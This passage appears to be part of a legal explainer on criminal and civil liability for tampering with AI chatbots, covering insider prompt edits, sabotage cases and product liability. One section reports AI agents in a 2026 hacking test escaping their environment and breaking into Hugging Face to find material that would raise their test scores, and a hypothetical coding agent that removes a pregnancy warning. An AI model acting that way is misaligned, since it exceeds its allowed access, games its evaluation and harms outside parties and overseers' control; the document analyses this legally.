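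Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the cause. The chain could immediately take the chatbot offline and copy the altered prompt, but experimenting on the only copy before informing them might break this rule.

In the UK and the United States, none of the rules in this section would require the chain to report the wrong doses. The FTC could investigate afterwards if the answers injured customers, or if the chain had falsely promised that a pharmacist approved every answer. The UK's voluntary code encourages organisations to help people affected by a security incident. Separate rules for pharmacists may require a report, but no equivalent rules would cover a travel agent whose chatbot invented visa rules. Even in the EU, a small travel agent with a browser-only chatbot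 would generally have nothing to report under NIS2 or the Cyber Resilience Act, though it might still owe compensation to the people it misled.

Because of this gap, the GDPR also would not require the AI supplier to tell the pharmacy chain if one of the supplier's employees secretly altered the model and no personal data leaked. The chain may not know that it has customers to warn until the supplier tells it, so its contract should require the supplier to report suspected tampering within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, even if no data leaked.

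## What the person who tampers faces in law

The editor who doubled the painkiller dose could go to prison, even though the pharmacy chain may not have to report the tampering in Britain or the United States. Much of computer-crime law covers people who break into systems from outside, but this editor had a valid password and changed the prompt as part of the job. Whether that is a defence depends on which offence the prosecutor charges.

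### Access and damage in American law

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from the 1980s and covers practically any computer connected to the internet. The act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. It is also a crime to intentionally cause damage without authorisation by knowingly sending a program, information, code or command.

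The Supreme Court narrowed the access offence in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, had searched a government database for private reasons, although his department allowed searches only for work. The Court held that he had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, describes the result as a law of trespass, which people break by getting past a barrier, such as a login they have no right to use, but not by misusing something they were allowed to open. The Court did not decide whether a written policy can ever count as a barrier. Kerr, a law professor who had urged a narrow reading of the Act, thinks the test should be whether the person got past a check on their identity.

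The access offence probably doesn't apply to the pharmacy's editor, who opened the prompt with their own login. It could apply to a warehouse worker who borrowed the editor's password and read the prompt.

The damage offence, by contrast, can apply to someone who has permission to change the system. Michael Thomas managed IT operations at ClickMotive, a software and web-hosting company, and could change any setting on its network. After the company fired a friend of his, he spent a weekend deleting 625 backup files, forwarding executives' emails to himself and arranging for remote access to fail after he had left. He argued that his job included deleting files and taking systems offline, so no damage he did could be unauthorised. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *United States of America v. Michael Thomas* (Costa, 2017), reasoning that the question was whether he had permission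 for the particular act of damage.

ClickMotive had no specific policy on deleting backups, but its staff testified that general policies forbade destroying company assets. Experts said that neither routine maintenance nor a beginner's mistake would explain what Thomas had done. The trial judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in custody and ordered him to repay $131,391.

| Offence under the CFAA | Does it reach staff who have valid access? | What the person must have intended | Longest prison term for a first offence |
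|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information through unauthorised access | Only if they enter an area closed to them | The access | 1 year, or 5 if done for gain, to further another wrong, or for information worth over $5,000 |
| Intentional damage | Yes | The damage | 1 year, or 10 if it causes a listed harm, 20 for serious injury, and life for a death |
| Reckless damage after unauthorised access | No | The access, with recklessness about damage | 1 year, or 5 if it causes a listed harm |
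| Damage and loss after unauthorised access | No | The access only | 1 year |

The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, physical injury, a threat to public health, and an actual or potential change to someone's medical care. A hostile edit to a pharmacy's chatbot is therefore more likely to bring a long sentence than one to a travel agent's. The 20-year and life terms apply only if the person attempted to cause the injury or death, or caused it knowingly or recklessly.

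### Sabotage by employees and former employees

Davis Lu worked as a software developer for a company in Ohio, which The Akron Legal News identifies as Eaton. After a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities, he added code that crashed servers, and he deleted colleagues' profiles. He also wrote a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. He named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's list of user accounts. The kill switch activated on 9 September 2019, when the company put him on leave, and affected thousands of users worldwide.

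A jury convicted Lu of intentional damage in March 2025, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. The defence said it would appeal. Lu had searched for ways to hide processes and quickly delete files, which helped prosecutors show his intent.

Removing a departing employee's access on the same day is still right, but it would set off the sabotage if the employee had planted a kill switch like Lu's. The pharmacy would need to have caught the code earlier, when a second developer reviewed it.

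The twins Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter deleted about 96 databases after Opexus, a contractor that hosts data for US government agencies, fired them during a video call on 18 February 2025. Opexus had cut off Sohaib's access but not Muneeb's. Information Age's *Double trouble* reports that Muneeb spent the next 56 minutes issuing commands. He also asked an AI chatbot how to clear the system's logs, according to Sims, in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*.

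Because Muneeb's password still worked, a defence lawyer might argue that he was still allowed to use the account. American courts have generally held that a former employee's permission ends when the employer withdraws it, even if the account remains active, though the Supreme Court's decision in Van Buren leaves a little room to argue otherwise. The damage offence avoids this problem because nobody at Opexus had given the twins permission to delete the databases. Prosecutors charged both twins with conspiring to commit that offence.

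Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, though Sims reports that he later tried to withdraw the plea. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, along with password trafficking and a firearms offence. Sohaib no longer had access himself, but agreeing to take part in the crime can be enough for a conspiracy conviction. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges* puts his maximum sentence at 21 years. Its *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026.

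Prosecutors also have to show who did the tampering. In *USA v. Ibrahimshah Shahulhameed* (2015), an attack had disabled several of Toyota's servers. The company traced it to the defendant's laptop and user account, and the FBI and an independent investigator confirmed the finding. If the pharmacy's staff shared a login, the pharmacy could not trace tampering to one person's account in this way.

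### Whether the Grok edits were crimes

Lu, Thomas and the Akhters crashed systems or deleted files, but Grok kept running and answered questions as fluently as before after employees changed its prompt in February and May 2025. Banerjee and Aarne write that, as far as they know, nobody has tested the CFAA against employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

The access offence would probably fail if the employees were allowed to open and edit the live prompt. In May someone got round xAI's review process. If they did so by using a colleague's account or defeating a software lock, the access was unauthorised. If they only ignored a written rule, prosecutors would have to argue that such a rule is enough to make access unauthorised, a question the Supreme Court left open.

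For the damage offence, a prosecutor would have to prove three disputed points.

The edit must have caused damage, which the Act defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Courts disagree about how much impairment is enough. Costa cites a New York decision that found damage where a system no longer works as it did and has "an unwanted characteristic". A chatbot that brings up South African politics when someone asks about baseball fits that description. Costa also cites a Florida decision that required some loss in the completeness or usability of data. A defence lawyer would reply that Grok's prompt was still complete and usable after the extra sentence was added.

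The law also requires that the editor lacked permission. xAI described the May edit as unauthorised and against its internal policies, which is good evidence of this. But Costa tells courts to look at the "expected norms of intended use", and changing the prompt may have been part of the editor's ordinary work. Costa's decision also doesn't bind federal courts in California, where xAI was based in 2025, although they might follow it.

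Intent is the hardest point, because the editor must have meant to cause damage, not just to make the edit. According to Babuschkin, the employee in February thought the new line would help, so a conviction for that edit seems very unlikely. The May edit is a more plausible crime, since it directed Grok to give a particular political answer and the editor had avoided review. But someone who sincerely believed Grok was wrong about South Africa could say they were repairing it. No prosecution has become public.

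The pharmacy case would be easier to prosecute than either Grok edit. An editor who knowingly doubles a maximum dose can hardly claim to be improving the chatbot, and the chain would probably spend more than $5,000 finding and correcting the answers. An editor who got the dose wrong by misreading a leaflet has not committed this offence, however serious the consequences.

Two-person approval also helps the prosecution, because an editor who had to bypass it can't easily claim to have thought one person's approval was enough.

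### British and European law

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also treats access and impairment as separate offences. Under section 3, a person commits an offence if they do something to a computer that they know is unauthorised, and either intend to impair a program or the reliability of data or are reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years. An act is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to decide whether it may be done nor consent from someone who has that right.

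This would suit a prompt edit better than the American damage offence does. An employee who skips approval to insert a political opinion, and doesn't care whether the answers become unreliable, could be guilty without wanting to do any harm. The knowledge requirement still protects an editor who accidentally pastes a draft into the wrong window.

EU Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalise certain attacks on information systems, including intentionally altering computer data "without right", meaning without permission from the system's owner or the law. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that the chatbot worked any worse afterwards, so an unapproved edit to a system prompt fits this definition almost exactly. However, member states may exempt minor cases, which might include adding a single sentence that is removed within the hour. National law must set a maximum prison sentence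 of at least two years, or at least five if the attack causes serious damage or hits critical infrastructure.

The directive's introduction adds that breaking an employer's rules on private use of a computer should not by itself make access a crime. European law therefore reaches much the same result as the Supreme Court did for Van Buren.

| What the person did | United States | United Kingdom | EU directive |
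|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed a password and rewrote the prompt | Access offence, and probably damage | Unauthorised access, and probably impairment | Illegal access and data interference |
| Had edit rights and secretly doubled a dose | Probably intentional damage | Probably impairment | Data interference |
| Had edit rights and skipped approval, meaning to help | Probably no offence | Depends on what they knew and what risk they took | Possibly data interference, unless minor |
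| Pasted the wrong draft by mistake | No offence | No offence | No offence |

### Theft of AI secrets

Copying a model is a different crime from altering it. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. While working with technology companies in China, he had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train and run AI models, but this did not change the answers any Google model gave.

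The prosecutors in Ding's case had to show that the documents were trade secrets, that he knowingly took them, and, for the espionage counts, that he intended or knew that this would benefit the Chinese government. They didn't need to show damage to a computer. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with ten for most serious cases of intentional computer damage.

Banerjee and Aarne think that the Economic Espionage Act, under which the jury convicted Ding, would clearly apply to insiders who tamper with models when a foreign government is involved. The statute covers altering a trade secret without authorisation as well as copying one, which supports their view. Secret model weights could qualify as a trade secret, but a system prompt that the company has published on GitHub could not.

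### Suing the person responsible

An employer may care more about recovering its costs than about a prison sentence. After ByteDance dismissed the intern for interfering with a model's training in 2024, it sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. No judgment seems to be public, so the case doesn't establish what a court would award for sabotaged training.

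In the United States, the CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator within two years. The claim must involve one of the more serious harms, such as a loss of $5,000 or more, an injury or an effect on medical care. Loss includes the reasonable cost of investigating the violation and restoring the system. If sabotage ruined ten days of training on 1,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each, repeating the work would cost $480,000, and the developer could argue that this was the cost of restoring the model. The developer would find it much harder to recover the value of being first to market.

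Few employees could pay such a sum. A criminal court can also order restitution, which saves the employer a separate lawsuit. The court did so in Thomas's case. But an order doesn't guarantee payment, as the Justice Department warns potential victims of the Akhters. The pharmacy chain may do better to claim on its insurance.

### Researchers who test in good faith

CodeWall and Hacktron entered other companies' systems to report the flaws. The access offence has no exception for good motives, so a researcher who bypasses an access control and reads data meets its definition, even if they report everything the same day.

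Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* welcomed the Van Buren decision as a protection for researchers. The decision helps those who only break a website's terms of use, for instance by putting forbidden questions to a public chatbot. It is much less helpful for intrusions like these two. CodeWall could argue that an endpoint without a login is an open gate, but it then used SQL injection to reach a database that McKinsey had never offered to the public. Hacktron used access tokens that belonged to OpenAI's employees.

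Researchers rely mainly on the company's permission for legal protection. If they go beyond it, the Justice Department's policy since 2022 has been that federal prosecutors should decline to charge them for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must be trying to find or fix flaws and must take care to avoid harm. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money for keeping quiet doesn't qualify. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop the company from suing.

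British researchers have had less protection. The Computer Misuse Act has long lacked a defence for security research, and in December 2025 the government said it was working on one. The EU directive's introduction says the directive does not impose criminal liability on people whom a company has engaged to test its security, but this does little to protect researchers who were not invited.

The pharmacy can remove much of this uncertainty by publishing a short policy that lists its systems, forbids testers to copy or change customers' records, and promises not to sue anyone who follows the rules. But it can't give permission on behalf of others, so a tester who goes from the pharmacy's server into the AI company's systems needs the AI company's consent too.

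### Executives who order a forbidden change

Suppose the pharmacy promises on its website that a pharmacist approves every change to the chatbot's medical advice. The chief executive then orders a developer to make the chatbot promote the chain's own painkillers, without a pharmacist's approval.

Computer-crime law often won't cover tampering ordered by a company's chief executive, because the act is a crime only if the company hasn't permitted it, and a chief executive can usually give that permission. A promise to customers doesn't by itself take that power away. That may change if the board has adopted a binding rule that nobody can overrule the chief pharmacist on medical content. The chief executive then has no right to authorise an edit to that content, and could become a party to the offence by ordering it. A developer who believed the order was valid would probably have a good defence,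 but one who helped hide the change from the board would not.

Fraud and consumer law are the more likely routes, because they concern what the company told outsiders. Banerjee and Aarne mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a precedent for abuse by senior people. Volkswagen's own engineers had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised official tests and reduced emissions only during them, so nobody had hacked the cars. American prosecutors charged a conspiracy to defraud the government and to violate the Clean Air Act, and in 2017 a judge sentenced the Volkswagen manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years in prison.

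A false promise about a chatbot would rarely be so serious. The FTC can take action against executives personally if they took part in deceiving consumers or had the authority to stop it. Prosecutors would normally have to prove more, such as that the executive lied to obtain money. An executive who changes the published promise before changing the chatbot may avoid a deception claim, though customers may still complain about the chatbot's advice.

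### When the intruder is an AI system

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026), the models were looking for material that would raise their test scores, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own. KQED points out that the models had instructions to hack, but none to break into another company's servers.

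An AI model can't be a defendant under the CFAA, which applies to people, companies and other legal entities. Prosecutors would have to charge OpenAI or its staff and prove that one of them had the necessary intent. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Ballard Spahr, no court has decided how to establish that intent when the intruder is an AI system.

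Cohen and colleagues think a case is possible under the reckless damage provision, because a company may be ignoring a known risk if it tells a very capable model to exploit software flaws, turns off the model's safeguards and leaves it some connection to the outside world. They also point to two earlier cases. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread across a network and caused damage without further instructions from him. In 2021 a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car.

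The argument has a weak point, because recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the person must still have accessed the computer intentionally. Morris meant his program to enter other people's machines and Porsche meant to update its customers' cars, though both were mistaken about the consequences. OpenAI apparently did not mean its models to enter Hugging Face, so neither case helps show that its access was intentional.

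A prosecutor might fill the gap with evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew. California alleges that the company missed or ignored warnings for six weeks before the attack. If employees realised that agents were entering outsiders' systems and let them continue, a jury might infer that they accepted the intrusions as part of the test. Merely failing to read the warnings looks like carelessness, which isn't enough for the access offence.

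In Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, President Trump directed the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That may lead to more investigations, but an executive order can't remove a statute's intent requirement.

Hugging Face would face a similar obstacle over intent if it sued under the CFAA, because a civil claim requires a violation of the Act. The Act also excludes claims for negligent design or manufacture of software. OpenAI could argue that a complaint about poor safeguards is such a claim, and Hugging Face could reply that its complaint is about an attack. A negligence claim under state law would not require proof of intent.

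On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, alleging that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. These are civil claims, so Bonta doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the hack to happen. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety precautions.

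The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI has described the incident as evidence that AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". These descriptions may both be true, since a company can foresee a danger without intending it. OpenAI's description is therefore a much better answer to a criminal charge than to California's lawsuit.

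OpenAI also objects that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The objection has some merit, given the break-ins by Anthropic's models that month. But Anthropic's mistake doesn't make OpenAI's precautions adequate. The cases also differ, because Anthropic believed that its tests had no connection to the internet.

The complaint says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly reported 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the more than 80 incidents are self-reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

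California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a small sum for OpenAI. If each of the roughly 17,000 actions that Hugging Face recorded counted, it would be $42.5 million. The state's other demands could matter more. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

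Other states may follow. In August, a coalition of 15 states led by Iowa demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In their letter, quoted by City & State PA (2026), the states suggest that the company may have broken state and federal law, particularly on consumer protection and data privacy.

The same gap in criminal law could affect a much smaller company. Suppose a developer asks the pharmacy's coding agent to shorten the chatbot's answers, and the agent rewrites the system prompt and removes the warning about pregnancy. The agent can't commit a crime, and the developer didn't intend any damage. If the developer had seen the agent do this twice before and gave it write access again, they were reckless. In the United States that still isn't a crime for someone with valid access, because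 the only damage offence that applies to them requires intent.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce an AI system's safeguards, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved the decision. This record can help rebut a charge of recklessness. It can also prove that the company knew about the danger, so it will help only a company that acted on what it wrote down.

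## What the operator owes the people harmed

Imprisoning the person who doubled the painkiller dose doesn't compensate the injured customer. The customer will usually sue the pharmacy chain, because police may never find an intruder and a dishonest employee may have no money. The chain will want to argue that it was hacked or that an employee broke its rules.

To defeat a European claim over leaked data, the operator must prove that its own failings didn't cause the damage. In a negligence claim, the customer normally has to prove that the operator was careless. Under the EU's new product liability rules, even a careful operator may have to pay.

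### Compensation for leaked personal data

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage caused by an infringement of the regulation. The controller avoids liability only if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice show how hard this is to prove.

In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had stolen data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it. One of these people, VB, sued the agency for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might misuse her data, or even blackmail or kidnap her. The agency replied that it couldn't be liable for a malicious attack by people who weren't its employees. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she hadn't proved that the agency's security was at fault.

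In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the Court of Justice held that controllers must prove their security was appropriate. It reasoned that victims would rarely succeed if they had to prove that it was not. The court also held that being hacked is not in itself a defence. The hacked agency could avoid liability by proving that no breach of its own data protection duties had caused the damage.

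A national court must look at how the security measures worked in practice, and it can't simply adopt an expert's conclusion. A written rule requiring two-person approval will therefore be weak evidence if the pharmacy chain's software doesn't enforce it. Test results and records of blocked changes would be much better evidence.

The Court also accepted that fear of misuse can count as damage, even if nobody has misused the data yet. The person must still prove that they suffered this damage, and the national court must check that the fear is well founded.

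In the second ruling, *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), a German lawyer had told juris, which runs a legal database, to stop using his data for advertising, but he received three more leaflets. Juris blamed an employee for not following instructions. The Court held that a controller has to make sure its staff follow its instructions, so it can't escape liability just by blaming an employee who didn't. As in the Bulgarian case, the controller must prove that no breach of its own duties caused the damage.

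Juris didn't claim that its employee had acted maliciously. Taylor Wessing's *Data breaches not excused by employee error* (2024) notes that a controller might still argue that an employee was acting outside their duties and for their own purposes, an argument the Court did not address. European data protection authorities already regard an employee who takes data for private purposes as a third party, but they still expect the employer to have taken precautions, so the argument may not help the employer much.

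After an editor deleted the identity check, the chatbot disclosed the prescriptions of 600 customers, who could claim compensation under Article 82. The chain has almost no defence if any of 40 people could edit the live prompt without a second person's approval. If the software required that approval and the editor got round it by stealing a colleague's security key, the chain has a serious argument that its own failings played no part in the disclosure.

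Compensation under Article 82 is meant to cover the damage, not to punish, so a more serious infringement doesn't increase the amount. National courts set the amount. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for loss of control alone, in a case about data that strangers had collected from Facebook. At that rate the 600 customers would receive €60,000 in total, although their prescriptions are more sensitive than the phone numbers in the Facebook case and might justify more.

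### The Morrisons employee with a grudge

British employers often cite a ruling that seems to support the opposite conclusion, the UK Supreme Court's decision in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondent)* (2020). Andrew Skelton, an employee with a grudge against the supermarket chain Morrisons, copied its payroll data to a USB stick in November 2013 and posted it on a file-sharing website in January 2014. A court sentenced him to eight years in prison. More than 5,500 employees sued Morrisons.

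The claimants relied partly on vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong. It applies if the wrong was so closely connected with the employee's authorised work that a court can fairly treat it as part of the job. Skelton's task had been to send the payroll data to the company's auditors. The lower courts held Morrisons liable, but the Supreme Court overturned their decision.

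The Court found that publishing the data was not part of Skelton's job. He could publish it only because Morrisons had given it to him, but that was not enough to make the company liable, according to the Law Gazette's report of the case. His motive also mattered. *No vicarious liability for a 'personal vendetta'* (Nicholls, 2020) quotes Lord Reed's finding that Skelton was "pursuing a personal vendetta" rather than furthering his employer's business.

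The European and British results differ mainly because the European cases concerned a controller's liability for its own failings, while the British one concerned an employer's vicarious liability for an employee's wrong. Article 82 requires the controller to prove that its failings didn't cause the damage. The trial judge had already rejected the claim that Morrisons itself was to blame, finding only one lapse in its security, which hadn't caused the leak. Given those findings, Morrisons might well have won under Article 82 too.

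The ruling therefore gives little protection to a company with poor security. The UK GDPR contains the same right to compensation, and customers can use it whatever the employee's motive was. British courts may take the juris ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

RPC's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020) says that vicarious liability can still apply to data protection claims, but its reassurance that businesses won't be liable for a rogue employee is too broad for chatbots. Skelton, the employee in that case, had no authority to publish anything, whereas the pharmacy's editors are employed to change what the chatbot tells customers. An employee may also break the rules to help the company, as the xAI employee who edited Grok's prompt in February 2025 apparently meant to do, and the employer would then find it hard to argue that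 the employee was pursuing a vendetta.

Oddly, the emphasis on motive means that a customer who takes a wrong dose because of an overenthusiastic editor may have a better claim against the chain than one made equally ill by an editor who wanted revenge.

### When weak security makes a chatbot defective

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim for injury without proving that anyone was careless. They have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on a customer's phone or in the cloud, and a business can be liable even if it supplies the software free.

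The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. A customer who took a wrong dose could claim under it, but a traveller who bought the wrong ticket on a chatbot's advice could not.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Weak cybersecurity can make a product defective, for instance if the product doesn't meet security requirements that matter for safety. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will impose such requirements on the pharmacy's phone app. If a customer shows that the app didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury they suffered, the court will presume that the app was defective unless the chain proves otherwise.

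The company's liability for a defective product isn't reduced because a third party contributed to the damage. The directive's introduction gives the example of someone exploiting a security flaw. The company can't exclude its liability in its terms of use, and a warning under the chat window that answers may be wrong doesn't make a dangerous product safe. A court can reduce the compensation if the customer was at fault, for example by ignoring the maximum dose printed on the packet.

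But the rule on third parties applies only if the product was defective. If the pharmacy chain's security was excellent and an intruder used a flaw that nobody knew about, the chain would argue that its chatbot was as secure as anyone could expect. The customer would argue that a chatbot recommending twice the maximum dose is unsafe, whatever the cause.

The customer's argument is fairly strong, because the directive generally holds manufacturers responsible for software defects that arise after release while they still control the product, and a company that can update its software still has that control. The chain could also try the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland will continue to exclude this defence. No court has yet decided whether a well-protected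 product becomes defective when an intruder alters it.

The directive also says that information is not a product, which could be a bigger obstacle for the customer. In a 2021 case under the old product liability rules, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the physical paper.

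If an intruder changes a figure in one of the pharmacy's leaflets and the chatbot repeats it word for word, the chain can argue that the horseradish case applies. If the intruder rewrites the system prompt so that the chatbot composes dangerous answers, the customer can more easily argue that the software malfunctioned. It would be strange for compensation to depend on which file the intruder altered, and courts may well reject the distinction, but they haven't ruled on it yet.

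The directive makes it easier to get evidence. Once a customer has made a plausible case, the court can order the chain to disclose relevant logs and records. If the chain refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the customer shows that one is likely. Germany's new law goes further by letting courts order third parties, such as software suppliers, to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If a supplier refuses, though, the court won't presume that the chain's product was defective.

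### Who is liable after a substantial modification

A company counts as the manufacturer if it makes the product, or has somebody else make it and puts its own name on it. The pharmacy chain would therefore be the manufacturer of a chatbot it offers under its own brand. If the rented model is defective, the AI company is also liable to the customer, as the manufacturer of a component.

A person or company can become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. Product safety laws may define a substantial modification. Where they set no threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

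Suppose a supplier sells the chain a chatbot that carries the supplier's brand and is designed only to give opening hours. If the chain makes it calculate doses for individual patients without the supplier's consent, the chain probably becomes the manufacturer of the modified chatbot. The chain can avoid liability for injuries caused by a part of the chatbot that its change didn't affect. Adding a warning about a recalled cough syrup would not normally be a substantial modification, because it doesn't increase the risk.

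The supplier stays liable for a defect that arises after the sale if it made or agreed to the change that caused the defect. An intruder could also alter a chatbot enough to create a new hazard, but probably wouldn't become its manufacturer, because the directive covers products that people supply or use in the course of business. The companies in the supply chain therefore can't shift their liability to the intruder.

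### When the new rules start

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so it covers a chatbot launched on 9 December. The cutoff was originally 9 December, but the European Parliament and Council corrected it in May 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

The chatbot the pharmacy was running on 7 December therefore falls under the old rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* suggests that a later substantial modification or update could bring an older product under the new rules. A routine update probably wouldn't be enough, because the directive treats only substantially modified products as essentially new.

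Member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive into national law, and many started late. Reed Smith found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), though its government said it would meet the deadline.

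A directive doesn't by itself give one private party a claim against another. In a country that misses the deadline, the customer has to rely on existing national law, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as they can. The customer may also be able to claim compensation from the state for implementing the directive late.

Britain has not changed its law. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that on 8 October the Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the government won't decide whether to legislate until after a final report expected late that year.

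The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in 2025. Other claims over harm from AI still depend largely on each country's law (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

### Negligence and criminals in the United States

American negligence law varies by state, but a claimant generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, was careless, and thereby caused their injury. The defense that a criminal's act was the real cause tends to fail if the risk of that crime was the reason for taking care. For example, a landlord who leaves the front door's lock broken can't easily avoid liability for a burglary by blaming the burglar.

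Pennsylvania's Supreme Court applied this reasoning to hacking in 2018, after hackers stole the personal and financial data of about 62,000 current and former employees of the hospital group UPMC. The court let the employees' negligence claim proceed because UPMC had allegedly collected the data and stored it without adequate security. It held that the hackers' crime didn't remove UPMC's duty to protect the data. Courts in other states have been less willing to find such a duty. In 2019 Georgia's Supreme Court found no general duty to protect personal information, in a case about a spreadsheet that a state employee had emailed by mistake.

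A customer with a physical injury has a stronger claim than someone whose data leaked. American courts have long allowed people to sue when they were injured by reasonably relying on careless advice. After the published intrusions of 2025 and 2026, a chatbot operator would also struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack on its system prompt.

The operator can still win by showing that it took reasonable care. In 1986 a woman in New York died after taking a Tylenol painkiller capsule that somebody had laced with cyanide. A federal court dismissed the claims against the manufacturer and the shop in 1988. The bottle had several tamper-resistant features, and the court did not expect packaging to stop every determined poisoner. A pharmacy chain that separates its database permissions, signs its prompts and checks them every five minutes could make a similar argument.

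Under strict product liability, the customer would not have to prove carelessness, but American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the contents of a mushroom guide were not a product. Two readers had relied on the guide and needed liver transplants. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, over a teenager's suicide. She treated the app as a product only to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

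The injured pharmacy customer should therefore complain about the unprotected prompt, which is a matter of design, as well as the false sentence. In California, the customer would also have to contend with a 1985 state Supreme Court ruling that pharmacies are not strictly liable for the prescription drugs they dispense, because they mainly provide a service. The chain would argue that its chatbot is part of that service.

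Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still present evidence about what caused the injury, whether it was foreseeable, and who else was at fault. The pharmacy chain may therefore argue that a hacker was at fault, but not that its model acted on its own.

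AB 316 matters more when nobody can find out what happened. If the chain has no logs and can't show that anyone altered the prompt, the statute stops it from arguing in its defence that the model acted by itself. The same applies if the chain's coding agent removes the pregnancy warning while shortening the answers. The customer would still have to prove negligence or another ground for the claim, because AB 316 only removes that defence.

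### False and defamatory answers

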